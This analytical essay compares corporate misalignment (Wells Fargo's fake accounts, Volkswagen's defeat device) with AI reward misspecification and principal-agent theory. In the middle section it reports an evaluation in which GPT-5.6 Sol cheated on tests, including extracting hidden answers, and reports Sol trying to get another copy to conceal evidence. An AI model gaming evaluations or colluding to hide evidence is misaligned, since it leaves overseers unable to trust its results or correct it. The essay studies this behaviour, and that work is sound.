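Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days, and 900 days of that work can be divided among more people. A thousand workers would finish that part in 0.9 days, but the other 100 days of work would take as long as before. The project would take 100.9 days, which is only 9.9 times faster than one person working alone. Ten people would make it 5.3 times faster, and no number of people could make it more than ten times faster.

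Real organisations do worse than this because people spend time coordinating, which the formula leaves out. A thousand workers form 499,500 pairs, and if every pair had to talk, nobody would have time for other work. Companies use hierarchies and written rules to limit who has to talk to whom, but some information then fails to reach the people who need it.

An organisation can get past the limit only by shortening the serial part. It can sometimes do so by redesigning the work, but it can't hire somebody who thinks ten times as fast as other people. An AI system that performed every step ten times as fast would complete the same project in about ten days with the same number of workers, because it would also shorten the serial part, which extra workers can't do.

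### Throughput and latency

"Speed" can therefore mean throughput, which is how much work a system completes in a given time, or latency, which is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. Miles compares posting a disk full of data with sending it over an old dial-up connection. The disk may take days to arrive but delivers a huge amount of data at once, while the connection delivers the first piece almost immediately but takes a very long time to deliver the rest.

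Corporations can increase the number of decisions they make more easily than they can shorten the time each one takes. A bank may decide 5,000 loans a day and still take three weeks over each one. It can hire more officers to decide more loans and shorten the queues, but that doesn't reduce the time a credit manager needs to read a difficult file.

According to Miles, a system cannot have lower latency than its slowest component, and since corporations consist of people, they can't react faster than people do. This limit applies only to components that every decision has to pass through. A bank's software can block a suspicious card payment in under a second, because the bank has decided in advance what counts as suspicious and no employee needs to review the payment. Organisations can react very fast in situations they have foreseen, but they are slow when something new happens and people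 have to discuss it.

In Miles's view, this slowness sometimes lets governments keep up with corporations. Their relative speed is what matters. Regulators and courts are also slow, but the people in them think as fast as the people in the company. If a merger takes a year to arrange, officials have time to read the documents and forbid it.

An organisation's slowness gives outsiders time to intervene, but this helps only if they act. The Post Office went on prosecuting subpostmasters for years because the people who could have stopped it lacked the information or the will.

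An AI agent that could plan and act in minutes would remove much of that opportunity. People would then have to set limits beforehand, rely on software that reacts as fast as the agent, or make the agent wait for approval before important steps. Waiting for approval slows the agent to human speed and removes much of what made it worth using, so a firm with impatient competitors will be tempted to drop the requirement.

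### Where AI goes further

Yudkowsky lists differences between corporations and a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary superintelligent AI whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips. Several are differences in ability, and AI systems already partly have some of these abilities.

**Serial speed.** A language model can write a page in seconds, so AI performs some steps faster than people. Evidence about whole projects is harder to interpret. Hassabis writes that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered chess in hours from the rules alone. But it was this fast largely because it played huge numbers of practice games at the same time on many processors.

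METR's time horizons don't measure how fast an agent works. Even a fast agent may not finish a project sooner if people have to find and fix its mistakes, as OpenAI's staff sometimes do. AI that carries out long, varied projects from start to finish many times faster than people remains a conjecture.

**Copying.** A company that wants a second engineer as good as its best one has to find or train that person, which may take years. But anyone can download KataGo, a free program that plays Go at a superhuman level, and have an identical copy within minutes. AI developers also run a single language model for large numbers of users at once. This difference already matters, and it complicates laws that assume each agent is a distinct individual.

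Yudkowsky adds that the copies of his imagined AI would cooperate perfectly, but that doesn't follow from copying alone. If a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate, the copies have different instructions and information, and each may try to get the better of the other. Perfect cooperation would require the copies to share a goal that overrides their instructions, which would be a serious failure of control.

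Members of an organisation communicate in words, and an hour's meeting conveys only a small part of what one person knows. Within a neural network (the kind of program behind AlphaGo and language models), each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next at every step. Yudkowsky thinks this higher bandwidth might let an AI solve problems that need one big brain rather than many separate brains talking to each other.

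Go offers some support for this. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about a 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's leading player. Morse thought that KataGo's advantage in this match lay in judging positions and that Shin was the better calculator, although most people expect a computer to win by calculating further ahead. KataGo's network combines information from every point on the board into a single estimate of who is ahead and by how much. Nineteen people, each watching one column of the board, probably could not match that estimate by sharing what they saw.

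This is one teacher's opinion about three games, but organisations lack the mechanism he describes. Teams of AI agents also lose much of the advantage when they communicate in text. The AI "co-scientist" that Hassabis describes has agents debate hypotheses, much as a committee would. In a test at Imperial College London, it reached the same idea about antibiotic resistance that researchers there had spent years developing. Hassabis is describing his own company's product, and the test shows that the system could match an idea people already had.

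**Self-improvement.** A company can reorganise itself, but it can't redesign the brains of its staff. Yudkowsky also thinks companies show little interest in thinking better. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, and he suspects that's because the results often embarrass overconfident managers. He overlooks how much a group can gain from better methods, as the World Team did from Krush's analysis tree, though such methods don't make the individual members more capable.

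AI systems have begun to improve the technology they run on. Hassabis reports that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs, found a new way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Matrix multiplication is the basic operation in nearly all modern neural networks. AI developers also give agents a growing share of their research, but people still choose the problems and decide which results to use.

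Yudkowsky makes the larger claim that an AI could improve itself repeatedly, with each improvement helping it make the next, until it far surpassed every rival. No system has yet done this, and Amdahl's law describes one obstacle. If AI did nine-tenths of the research instantly while people did the rest at their present pace, progress would be at most ten times faster. That would still be an enormous change, and the limit would rise as AI took over more of the remaining tenth.

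**Strategic skill.** Move 37 was a small example of a strategy that people would almost never have found, and Go programs have become much stronger since then. Shin beat KataGo two games to one in 2026, but he started each game with a two-stone handicap, which Morse values at about 18 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

In the second game, Shin steered one corner into a long, difficult sequence he had memorised by studying KataGo's answers, and the program had no information about this preparation. According to Morse, KataGo predicted that the complications would defeat its opponent, but Shin played them perfectly. He also benefited somewhat because the organisers had turned down the features that make the program more aggressive in handicap games. FineArt, another Go program, wins about 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals who start with the same advantage.

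Yudkowsky expects a superintelligent AI to overcome large material disadvantages quickly, by cleverness alone. The match suggests that a prepared person can sometimes keep a modest head start against a superhuman strategist, though FineArt's record suggests that most people usually can't. We can infer little from either about business, politics or war, where the rules change, information is incomplete and an opponent may already have an army. No AI system has shown superiority in those fields comparable to KataGo's in Go.

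## How organisations come to pursue goals nobody chose

The rules of Go define a win exactly, so a program trained to win pursues the goal its makers had in mind. Few organisations have goals this easy to score. A bank's owners may want customers who trust it and stay for decades, but nobody can measure that by the end of the quarter. Managers therefore reward a proxy, something they can count and expect to rise and fall with what they want, such as the number of accounts each branch opens.

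Staff can raise a performance figure by doing the real work better or by finding an easier way to produce the same figure. Suppose a banker takes an hour to find out what a customer needs and sell it, but ten minutes to open an account that the customer will never use. In an eight-hour day, the banker can make eight useful sales. If a manager demands 13, the banker can make seven useful sales and open six accounts that will go unused. Recorded sales rise by more than 60 per cent, but customers get one fewer useful product.

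The organisation then promotes the people with the best figures, tells others to copy them and sets next year's target above this year's total. Methods that raise the figures become more common, whether or not anyone at the top knows how they work. After some years the organisation may be putting great effort into something that none of its owners or directors would have chosen as a goal.

The word "goal" can mean several things. An organisation's stated goal is the one it announces. Its rewarded goal is whatever its staff benefit from achieving or suffer for missing. Its revealed goal is the one that best explains what it does, especially when it has to give up one thing to get another. Outsiders can only infer a revealed goal, and the same behaviour may fit more than one.

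### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, built its business on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. Its stated goal was to sell them what they needed. From at least 2000 until 2016, it also published a "cross-sell metric", the average number of products per household, and presented the metric's growth to investors as proof that the strategy worked. In its February 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank admitted how it had achieved some of that growth, and prosecutors agreed not to bring charges if it kept to the terms.

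Wells Fargo's branches rewarded sales volume. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the independent directors of the bank's board states that a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day in early 2012 could earn a bonus of $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Fear seems to have mattered more than money, since employees who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses. Some senior bankers in Los Angeles and Arizona called their subordinates several times a day to check on sales.

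By about 2010, people in various parts of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, thought the sales plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. Thousands of employees turned to what the bank called "gaming". They forged signatures to open accounts and made up PINs to activate debit cards that customers had never requested. Some changed a customer's phone number or email address so the customer would not find out.

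The bank also tried to measure quality. It tracked the "funding rate", the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit, and from 2010 it could cut a district manager's bonus if the rate fell below 85 per cent. But the head of the Arizona region told one district manager to keep branches above 87.5 per cent, and mentioned the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100. Employees also learnt to fake the funding by moving a customer's money from an old account into the new one. Consultants later identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that employees might have opened without the customer's authorisation and funded in this way.

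Arizona rose from last to first in the bank's regional sales rankings within two years of that manager's arrival in 2007, through both good management and intense pressure. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank, held the manager up as a model, and witnesses said that leaders from other regions went to study her techniques.

False sales also raised later targets, because Community Bank leaders demanded growth over the previous year's total and rarely allowed for the false accounts in it. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, 100 of them false, and has to grow by 10 per cent a year while real demand stays at 900. It will need 200 false sales the next year, 310 the year after and 431 in the third, more than four times the original number, even though nobody has raised the growth rate.

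Many people knew about the gaming. In 2002 the bank fired a group of employees for it at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado. A 2004 internal memo recorded a rise in cases from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and an investigations manager called the problem a "growing plague" that year. Tolstedt herself warned in a 2004 email that managers who looked at "one metric alone" were asking for low-value accounts. By 2012 regional executives were regularly objecting to the sales plans. In October of that year, a senior colleague wrote that the division's head was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

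More senior people knew less or misread what they knew. In 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learnt that the bank had fired about 1 per cent of the division's staff for such violations, and he took this as a sign that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly. The directors first heard in 2014 that sales practices were a notable risk. They learnt only from settlements in September 2016 that the bank had fired about 5,300 people. This is the directors' own account of what they knew, and it favours them. The bank also admitted to prosecutors that the division's leaders had played down the problem to the board, but the board's inquiry had helped the prosecutors, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

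The bank's conduct when growth slowed is the best evidence of its actual goal. In 2013 it added accounts for sending money abroad to the metric without telling investors. The metric rose by 0.11 that year, with 0.04 coming from these accounts and the rest from products that had been inactive for at least a year. Executives later recognised that up to a tenth of the products in the metric had gone unused for the previous 12 months. They developed an alternative that counted only products in use, but never published it, partly because it might lead investors to ask about past sales. A bank mainly concerned with customers' needs would have had good reason to prefer the alternative.

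The gaming began no later than 2002 and lasted until 2016, when the bank abolished its product sales goals. It brought in millions of dollars in fees and interest that the bank had no right to collect. In September 2016 the bank announced settlements of $185 million, plus $5 million for customers (Wells Fargo, 2016). Its market value then fell by about $7.8 billion, and the 2020 agreement cost it another $3 billion.

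### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators, not Volkswagen itself, set the proxy measure that the company cheated on. They wanted cleaner air but could not follow every car, so they required manufacturers to show that their cars met the limits in standard laboratory tests, in which a car runs through a published sequence of speeds on rollers. A statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice describes how it cheated.

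In 2006 supervisors in Volkswagen's engine development department realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter limits on nitrogen oxides due in 2007 and also attracted enough American buyers. Engineers working under them created software that detected when a car was undergoing the published test. The car met the limits during the test but switched to another mode on the road, where its emissions were sometimes 35 times the limit. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a larger engine that used a solution of urea and water to clean the exhaust. Its cars injected less of the solution on the road, so engineers could fit a smaller tank and leave buyers a bigger boot.

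Volkswagen could cheat on emissions tests without anyone at the company wanting pollution. Its stated goal was "clean diesel", but it rewarded making cars that passed the test and sold well. Its conduct showed that it would sacrifice clean air when these goals conflicted.

Some engineers objected in the autumn of 2006. At a meeting that November, a supervisor decided to continue and essentially told those present not to get caught. Another supervisor let the project proceed after a contentious meeting in October 2007. When parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode for too long, which strained the exhaust system. They used a document to explain this to two supervisors, who told them to destroy it.

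The engineers then improved the software. A car would now start in road mode and switch to test mode only when it detected a test, partly by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Several employees again expressed concern, and a supervisor again gave permission. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers that it was an improvement.

Volkswagen's deception lasted from about May 2006 to November 2015 and involved about 585,000 cars in the United States. After university researchers found the discrepancy in road tests in 2014, supervisors had staff give regulators false explanations for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told regulators that some cars treated their emissions differently during tests. Around that time, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents.

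Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The department later announced that a judge had accepted the company's guilty plea to three felonies. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the scandal's total cost was estimated at about $21 billion. The facts agreed in the plea concern supervisors below the management board and do not settle what the board knew. They also draw heavily on an inquiry that Volkswagen commissioned, according to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*.

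Wells Fargo is a better example than Volkswagen of a goal that nobody chose. As far as the findings show, no Wells Fargo executive set out to open a million false accounts, whereas identifiable supervisors at Volkswagen approved the software more than once. But those supervisors were also responding to demands they could not meet honestly, for a diesel that would both pass the test and appeal to American buyers.

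### Proxy measures in AI

AI developers reward proxy measures too. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure rates what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score leaves out something the developers care about, a flaw called reward misspecification, the model may learn behaviour that scores well but is unwanted.

In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, Wei Jiang, a business professor at Emory University, describes researchers who asked an AI system to design a railway network with the lowest possible risk of collision. Its solution was to stop all the trains. Jiang does not name the researchers, so the story is an illustration more than evidence. Jiang also describes simulated markets in which AI systems learnt to place orders and quickly cancel them, because this moved prices in their favour. When a human trader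 does this with intent to deceive, it is a crime called spoofing.

A model may also game the test meant to measure it. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

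The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Task length at which Sol succeeds half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

On the lowest figure, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. Counting every cheat as a failure understates Sol's ability if it could have done some of the tasks honestly, while counting every cheat as a success may credit it with tasks it couldn't do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none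 of the three figures robust. Wells Fargo's investors faced a similar difficulty, because one of the bank's metrics counted both products customers used and products they didn't know they had.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also believes the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of Sol.

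Sol and the bank's staff both had a measurable target and an easier way to reach it than the one the people in charge intended, but their motives had different sources. A banker who opened a false account was thinking of consequences such as a bonus or a reprimand. The reason to open false accounts would disappear with the target, because the job had not given the banker a taste for them. As Wells Fargo moderated its sales goals from 2013 and paid more attention to misconduct, the funding rate rose from below 80 per cent in 2012 to more than 95 per cent by 2016. Tighter checks and high staff turnover make it hard to tell how much of this rise was due to the change in goals.

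METR, however, was testing a finished model and did not reward it for passing. The most likely explanation is that Sol's training had rewarded similar shortcuts and left it with a tendency to take them. If so, developers have to retrain the model to remove the tendency, because it would persist even if they withdrew the reward, as a bank can do by abolishing a sales target.

If developers use further training to penalise the cheating they catch, a model may learn to hide its cheating better instead of stopping. METR therefore found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly easy to see, and would worry more if a later model showed much less of it. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. After the failures of 2012, Volkswagen's engineers similarly made their software better at recognising tests instead of removing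 the software.

Sol's behaviour also counts against Jiang's claim that a misaligned AI does not resist its instructions but obeys them too well. That claim fits the stopped trains, but not a model that uses methods its task disallows.

### Are corporations already runaway maximisers?

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross has described corporations as "slow AIs". O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, takes up the phrase and argues that companies already behave like the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, except that they maximise profit and shareholder value. Human directors and executives are supposed to restrain the company, but he notes that companies pay them in share options, which gives them the same reward as the company itself. One of his examples is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and lobbied regulators to limit the warnings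 doctors would receive.

Wells Fargo supports O'Reilly's point about pay, because growth in the cross-sell metric affected what some executives earned. But it fits badly with his claim that companies maximise shareholder value, because the bank protected that metric for years and this cost shareholders billions of dollars. Purdue's campaign harmed the public but served its owners, at least for a time, whereas Wells Fargo's conduct harmed both. That makes Wells Fargo misaligned in more ways than O'Reilly's theory predicts, but also less like a profit maximiser.

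O'Reilly recommends that companies and AI developers pursue several goals at once instead of maximising one. He compares profit to petrol, which a driver needs but which is not the purpose of the trip. The funding rate at Wells Fargo suggests that adding goals will not be enough if each one is another number that staff can fake.

Yudkowsky argues that corporations do not consistently maximise anything. He cites "coherence theorems", which show that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximising a single quantity. He argues that neither people nor companies made of people are consistent in those ways. An executive may pass up a profitable act for fear of personal liability, and some companies act as if their executives were lazy even when rivals threaten them. Wells Fargo was similarly inconsistent. It set targets that pushed employees to sell customers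 more than they wanted, and each year it fired about 1% of those employees for the methods they used. The bank would have kept them if it were only maximising its cross-sell metric, and it would have dropped the targets if it put customers first.

Yudkowsky also argues that staff would balk at extreme acts. He accepts that tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically towards outsiders, but thinks their employees might still refuse to help turn people into paperclips. He can imagine a board manoeuvring itself into destroying everyone, including the directors, but thinks companies rarely act as one against the personal interests of everybody in them. Even if a company gained from murdering a rival's chief executive, some of the benefit would go to people other than those who took the greatest legal risks.

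Employees' willingness to refuse limits what a company will do, but the limit is high. Thousands of people at Wells Fargo falsified records or misled customers, and Volkswagen went ahead with the project despite objections from engineers. At both companies the harm fell mostly on strangers, and much of it was hard to see. These cases can't show how often staff succeed in stopping a scheme, because schemes stopped early seldom lead to prosecution.

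Gopnik observed that people became healthier and safer in the age of corporations, though she allowed that industrialisation had also brought setbacks. Her observation challenges O'Reilly, who writes that companies see humans as "a cost to be eliminated". Corporations could plausibly have contributed to the improvement. Profit is often a fair proxy for serving people, since customers who dislike a baker's bread can buy it elsewhere. That safeguard was missing in both scandals because Wells Fargo's customers often did not know about the accounts, and Volkswagen's customers could not see the nitrogen oxides, which other people had to breathe.

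Hillis answered Gopnik that the balance of power matters. He thought that government was responding more to corporations and less to people, because a large company can follow the details of every bill in Congress and an individual can't. Companies also use their resources to buy technology that helps them gain more resources. The political scientist Robert Axelrod added that a small restaurant wants to make money and survive, while a huge chain can also try to influence its regulators and, through advertising, its customers.

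If Hillis and Axelrod are right, profit may become a worse proxy for human welfare as companies grow, because the companies gain influence over the laws and choices that keep profit tied to welfare. This could happen even if no company were a coherent maximiser, so Yudkowsky's objection does not rule it out. Hillis did not think the outcome had to be horrifying.

The historical record Gopnik cites is weaker evidence about AI. Yudkowsky points out that corporations operate among rivals, governments and trading partners of comparable strength, all made up of people who think at the same speed. Corporations have done whatever good they have done under those conditions, and with staff who could refuse. A superintelligent AI that outmatched everyone around it would not be restrained by comparable powers or by staff.

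## Controlling a delegate through pay, contracts and training

Wells Fargo wanted its bankers to sell customers products they needed, but rewarded them for something else. Economists call this kind of problem the principal-agent problem. A delegate has her own aims and usually knows more about her work than the principal, the person she does it for, so she can serve herself at the principal's expense. Economists have spent half a century working out how far pay and contracts can prevent this. Writers on AI alignment have borrowed their theory, since developers and users also delegate work to something that may not do quite what they want. But several of the theory's results depend on assumptions about human employees.

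### What delegation costs

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) divides the costs of delegation, which it calls agency costs, into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and steering the delegate, including inspections, pay schemes and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the delegate spends to guarantee the principal good conduct, or compensation for bad conduct. The residual loss is the value lost through whatever still goes wrong.

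Suppose a restaurant owner moves abroad and hires a manager. She pays an accountant £6,000 a year to check the books, and the manager spends £1,000 on an insurance policy that would repay her if he stole from the till. He still gives his friends free dinners and neglects the kitchen, which costs her another £8,000. The agency costs come to £15,000. She could reduce the £8,000 by paying for more checks, but beyond some point each extra pound spent on the accountant would save her less than a pound. So some misconduct remains even when both have made the best arrangements they can.

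When a company gives programming work to an AI agent, the hours its staff spend reading the agent's code are a monitoring cost, and the faults they miss are a residual loss. The agent can't offer a bond because it owns nothing it could forfeit, but its developer could offer a guarantee.

Jensen and Meckling found agency costs at every level of a firm, because a manager who answers to the board also relies on subordinates. They denied that a firm is like an individual, calling it a legal fiction that ties together many contracts between people, and compared its "behavior" to that of a market. Spiegel, who regards group agents as shorthand for their members, could agree. If they are right, reformers can correct an organisation's conduct by changing its members' incentives, but they can't do the same with a language model, because it has no members.

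### A model of pay

The usual model of incentive pay has one delegate and one task. An employer can see how much a salesperson sells but not how hard she tries, and her sales also depend on luck:

output = effort + noise

pay = a + b × output

Here a is a fixed wage and b is the share of output she keeps. The noise averages zero and has variance σ². Effort costs her ½·c·effort², so each further bit of effort is more tiresome than the last. She also dislikes uncertain pay. The model assumes that she values it at its average minus ½·r times its variance, where r measures her aversion to risk. The variance of her pay is b²σ², so the job is worth this much to her:

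a + b·effort − ½·c·effort² − ½·r·b²·σ²

One more unit of effort earns her b and costs her c·effort, so she raises her effort until it equals b/c. The fixed wage divides the gains between her and the employer without affecting how hard she works, and it has to be high enough that she doesn't leave for another job.

The two of them together gain the output minus the cost of her effort and the cost of the risk she bears. If we substitute b/c for effort, the share that makes this joint gain largest is

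b = 1 / (1 + r·c·σ²)

This is the simplest case of a more general formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. With r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 1, the best share is one third. If we measure money in thousands of pounds a week, the possibilities look like this:

| Share of output (b) | Average output | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
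| 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 1/3 | £333 | £56 | £111 | £167 |
| 1 | £1,000 | £500 | £1,000 | −£500 |
| 1, with no noise | £1,000 | £500 | £0 | £500 |

The last row shows the ideal. When there is noise, the salesperson would work just as hard if she kept the full value of her sales, but she would need another £1,000 a week to put up with the uncertainty. Under the best contract, she makes a third of the ideal effort and the joint gain is a third of the ideal. If the employer could measure her work more accurately and cut σ² to a quarter of its current value, the best share would double to two thirds and the joint gain would double to £333 a week, so better measurement would be worth up to £167 a week.

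### When the principal can measure only part of the work

The model predicts more incentive pay than employers offer. Many pay a fixed wage even though they have good measures of output and their staff would respond to a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this by assuming that the delegate has more than one task, so incentive pay affects which work gets done as well as how much. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or clear writing, which nobody measures.

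One of their results concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure how quickly he finishes, but not his attention to detail, and a renovation without any attention to detail is worthless to her. The builder doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and within those hours he doesn't care how he divides his time.

Suppose that number is eight hours a day, and that the value of the job is the hours he spends on detail multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. On a fixed fee, he will happily divide his day as the owner asks, and four hours on each gives a value of 16. If she adds any bonus for speed, however small, each hour he spends on detail costs him part of the bonus. He may now work ten hours, but he will spend all of them on speed, and the value falls to zero. The owner should therefore pay a fixed fee, even if the builder is not averse to risk.

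The result is this extreme because, in the model, an hour on one task is a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. If doing the measured task well makes the unmeasured one easier, a bonus helps with both. Most jobs fall between these two cases. In general, the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives for competing parts should be.

Some evidence on pay fits this. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that people who ran franchised fast-food restaurants kept at least 90 per cent of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically received no bonus at all. They attribute the difference to the franchisee's ownership of the restaurant's future value, which gives him a reason not to neglect it for this month's sales. A sales bonus would tempt a salaried manager, who has no such stake, to run the place down.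 Other explanations are possible, but the comparison is a good one because the restaurants are otherwise so alike.

An employer can also put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give a bonus only to the person in the first. Or she can forbid distractions, for example by banning private business during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that such bans are most useful where performance is hard to measure, because the employer can't then use a bonus to make the main job more attractive. People who use AI agents can apply both remedies. For example, a company can withhold the tools an agent would need for anything outside its task, whatever its goals.

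Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the multi-task result to training. Developers can fairly easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. Developers who make the first reward as strong as possible may therefore get a worse driver than those who deliberately keep it weak.

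The advice seems right, but the mechanism is different. The builder neglects detail because his time is limited. Training leads a model to neglect whatever the score leaves out whenever that raises the score, and would do so even if the model had unlimited time. The fixed fee also has no exact counterpart in training. The builder does decent work without a bonus because he has habits and some pride in the job, whereas a system that starts from nothing learns nothing without a reward. Language models fall in between because they learn from human writing before any reward is applied, so a weak reward leaves them closer to the conduct they learnt from that writing.

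### Wages for something that doesn't need money

Most of the terms in the pay model have no clear counterpart in an AI agent. The fixed wage stops the salesperson from leaving, but an AI agent has no other job to go to. The cost of effort is the rest she gives up by working, and an AI agent gives up no rest. Running the agent does require chips and electricity, but the principal pays for them.

The salesperson needs compensation for uncertain income because she has to pay rent every month, and a model has no such expense. Models may still be risk-averse in the choices they make. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reports that in experiments, language models often choose as textbook economic agents would, with consistent preferences about risk and time. But if a model prefers safe investments when it manages somebody's savings, that does not mean it needs compensation for bearing risk itself.

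If we set r to zero, the formula gives b = 1, so the delegate should keep everything she produces and pay the principal a fixed fee. Economists call this selling the firm to the delegate. For Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, the AI equivalent is giving the system the principal's whole objective instead of a score for one task. A program that labels photographs, for instance, would have to account for the lasting offence it causes when it labels people as animals, as Google's did. The formula helps little with AI, because nobody knows how to write down a principal's whole objective for a machine. With a salesperson, b = 1 is easy to arrange because money stands in for everything the owner could want to use it for.

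The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) concludes in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual incentives may not work on AI agents. Profit shares and penalties rely on a delegate's self-interest, and AI agents arguably have none. Developers might one day give them some, but Kolt thinks this could make matters worse. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, which is the problem that the law of delegation exists to solve.

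Kolt also argues that incentives address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense knows what they want but puts his own interests first. An AI customer-service agent that misstates a company's refund policy often does so because it can't handle an unfamiliar question, which a bonus wouldn't fix.

The argument about self-interest holds for wages, though a later question is whether AI agents could be influenced through assets they control. The argument about competence is weaker than it was. The ways GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests are not mistakes caused by a lack of ability. As agents become more capable, fewer of their failures will come from incompetence, and more will resemble the chief executive's. Incentives also still work on the people around the agent. A developer that loses customers when its agents cheat has a reason to train them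 better, even if the agents are indifferent to the loss.

### Training the delegate instead of paying it

An employer uses wages to give an employee a reason to do good work, but otherwise accepts her as she is. Reward in training changes the model itself rather than giving it something to spend, and the change remains after the rewards stop.

Training gives a developer powers that no employer has. An employer has to pay an employee enough to outweigh the wish to go home early, while a developer can try to produce a model without that wish. The developer can also test the model in thousands of invented situations before anyone relies on it, then discard or copy it depending on how it behaves. If training succeeds in giving the model a disposition to be honest, that disposition also operates when nobody is checking, which is when a bonus for honesty would fail.

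A developer can't be sure which disposition its training has produced. Suppose a company trains a model to handle complaints and scores it by how satisfied customers say they are. The model might come to aim at solving customers' problems, at pleasing customers, or at getting high ratings by any means. As long as every customer in training has a real problem and gives an honest opinion, all three aims lead to the same replies and the same scores. They lead to different behaviour when a customer demands a refund he isn't entitled to, or when the model finds that it can edit the ratings. More training of the same kind won't distinguish between the aims. The company has to think of the situations where they differ, and it can't be sure that it has thought of them all.

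Wages avoid much of this uncertainty because they rely on a motive that employers already understand. A firm needn't know an employee's character to predict that she would rather have £40,000 than £30,000. The pay model tacitly depends on people's long experience of what other people want. But *An Economy of AI Agents* concedes that, with AI agents, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

The philosopher Travis LaCroix draws the contrast differently in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026). He argues that human delegates have their own values, so conflict is possible from the start. An AI agent has no inherent values, because people program its objectives, and conflict arises only because they can't specify those objectives completely and correctly. He adds that conflicting aims are not enough to cause a principal-agent problem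 between people. If the principal could see everything the delegate knew and did, a suitable contract could in theory make a selfish delegate behave perfectly.

Training therefore has a disadvantage. A contract can make up for bad motives because it is separate from them. An AI agent's reward is supposed to produce its motives, and if the reward produces the wrong ones, only restrictions and supervision are left to counter them. But "programmed" is too strong a word for a language model. Developers program the scoring and the learning procedure, and then have to discover what aims, if any, the model has as a result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say more carefully that designer and machine start with a common goal in principle, but once training has begun with an imperfect reward, the machine can have interests that conflict with the designer's.

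LaCroix sorts failures of delegation to AI into three "axes". The objective may be wrong, the principal may be unable to tell what the system is doing, or the system may serve some principals while disadvantaging others. Success on one axis doesn't guarantee success on the rest. A police force's program might predict arrests exactly as intended and provide an explanation for every prediction, while the people it singles out still have no way to challenge it. He concludes that alignment is mainly a matter of governance, in which institutions keep renegotiating what counts as aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

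LaCroix is right that no training method can decide whose interests should count. But institutions that decide this still need a way to put their decision into effect. If developers can't tell which aims their training has produced, the machine may not have the aims the institutions chose, even if they chose fairly.

### Filling the gaps in contracts

The ideal remedy for conflicting aims would be a complete contract, which states what the delegate receives for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts fall far short of this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

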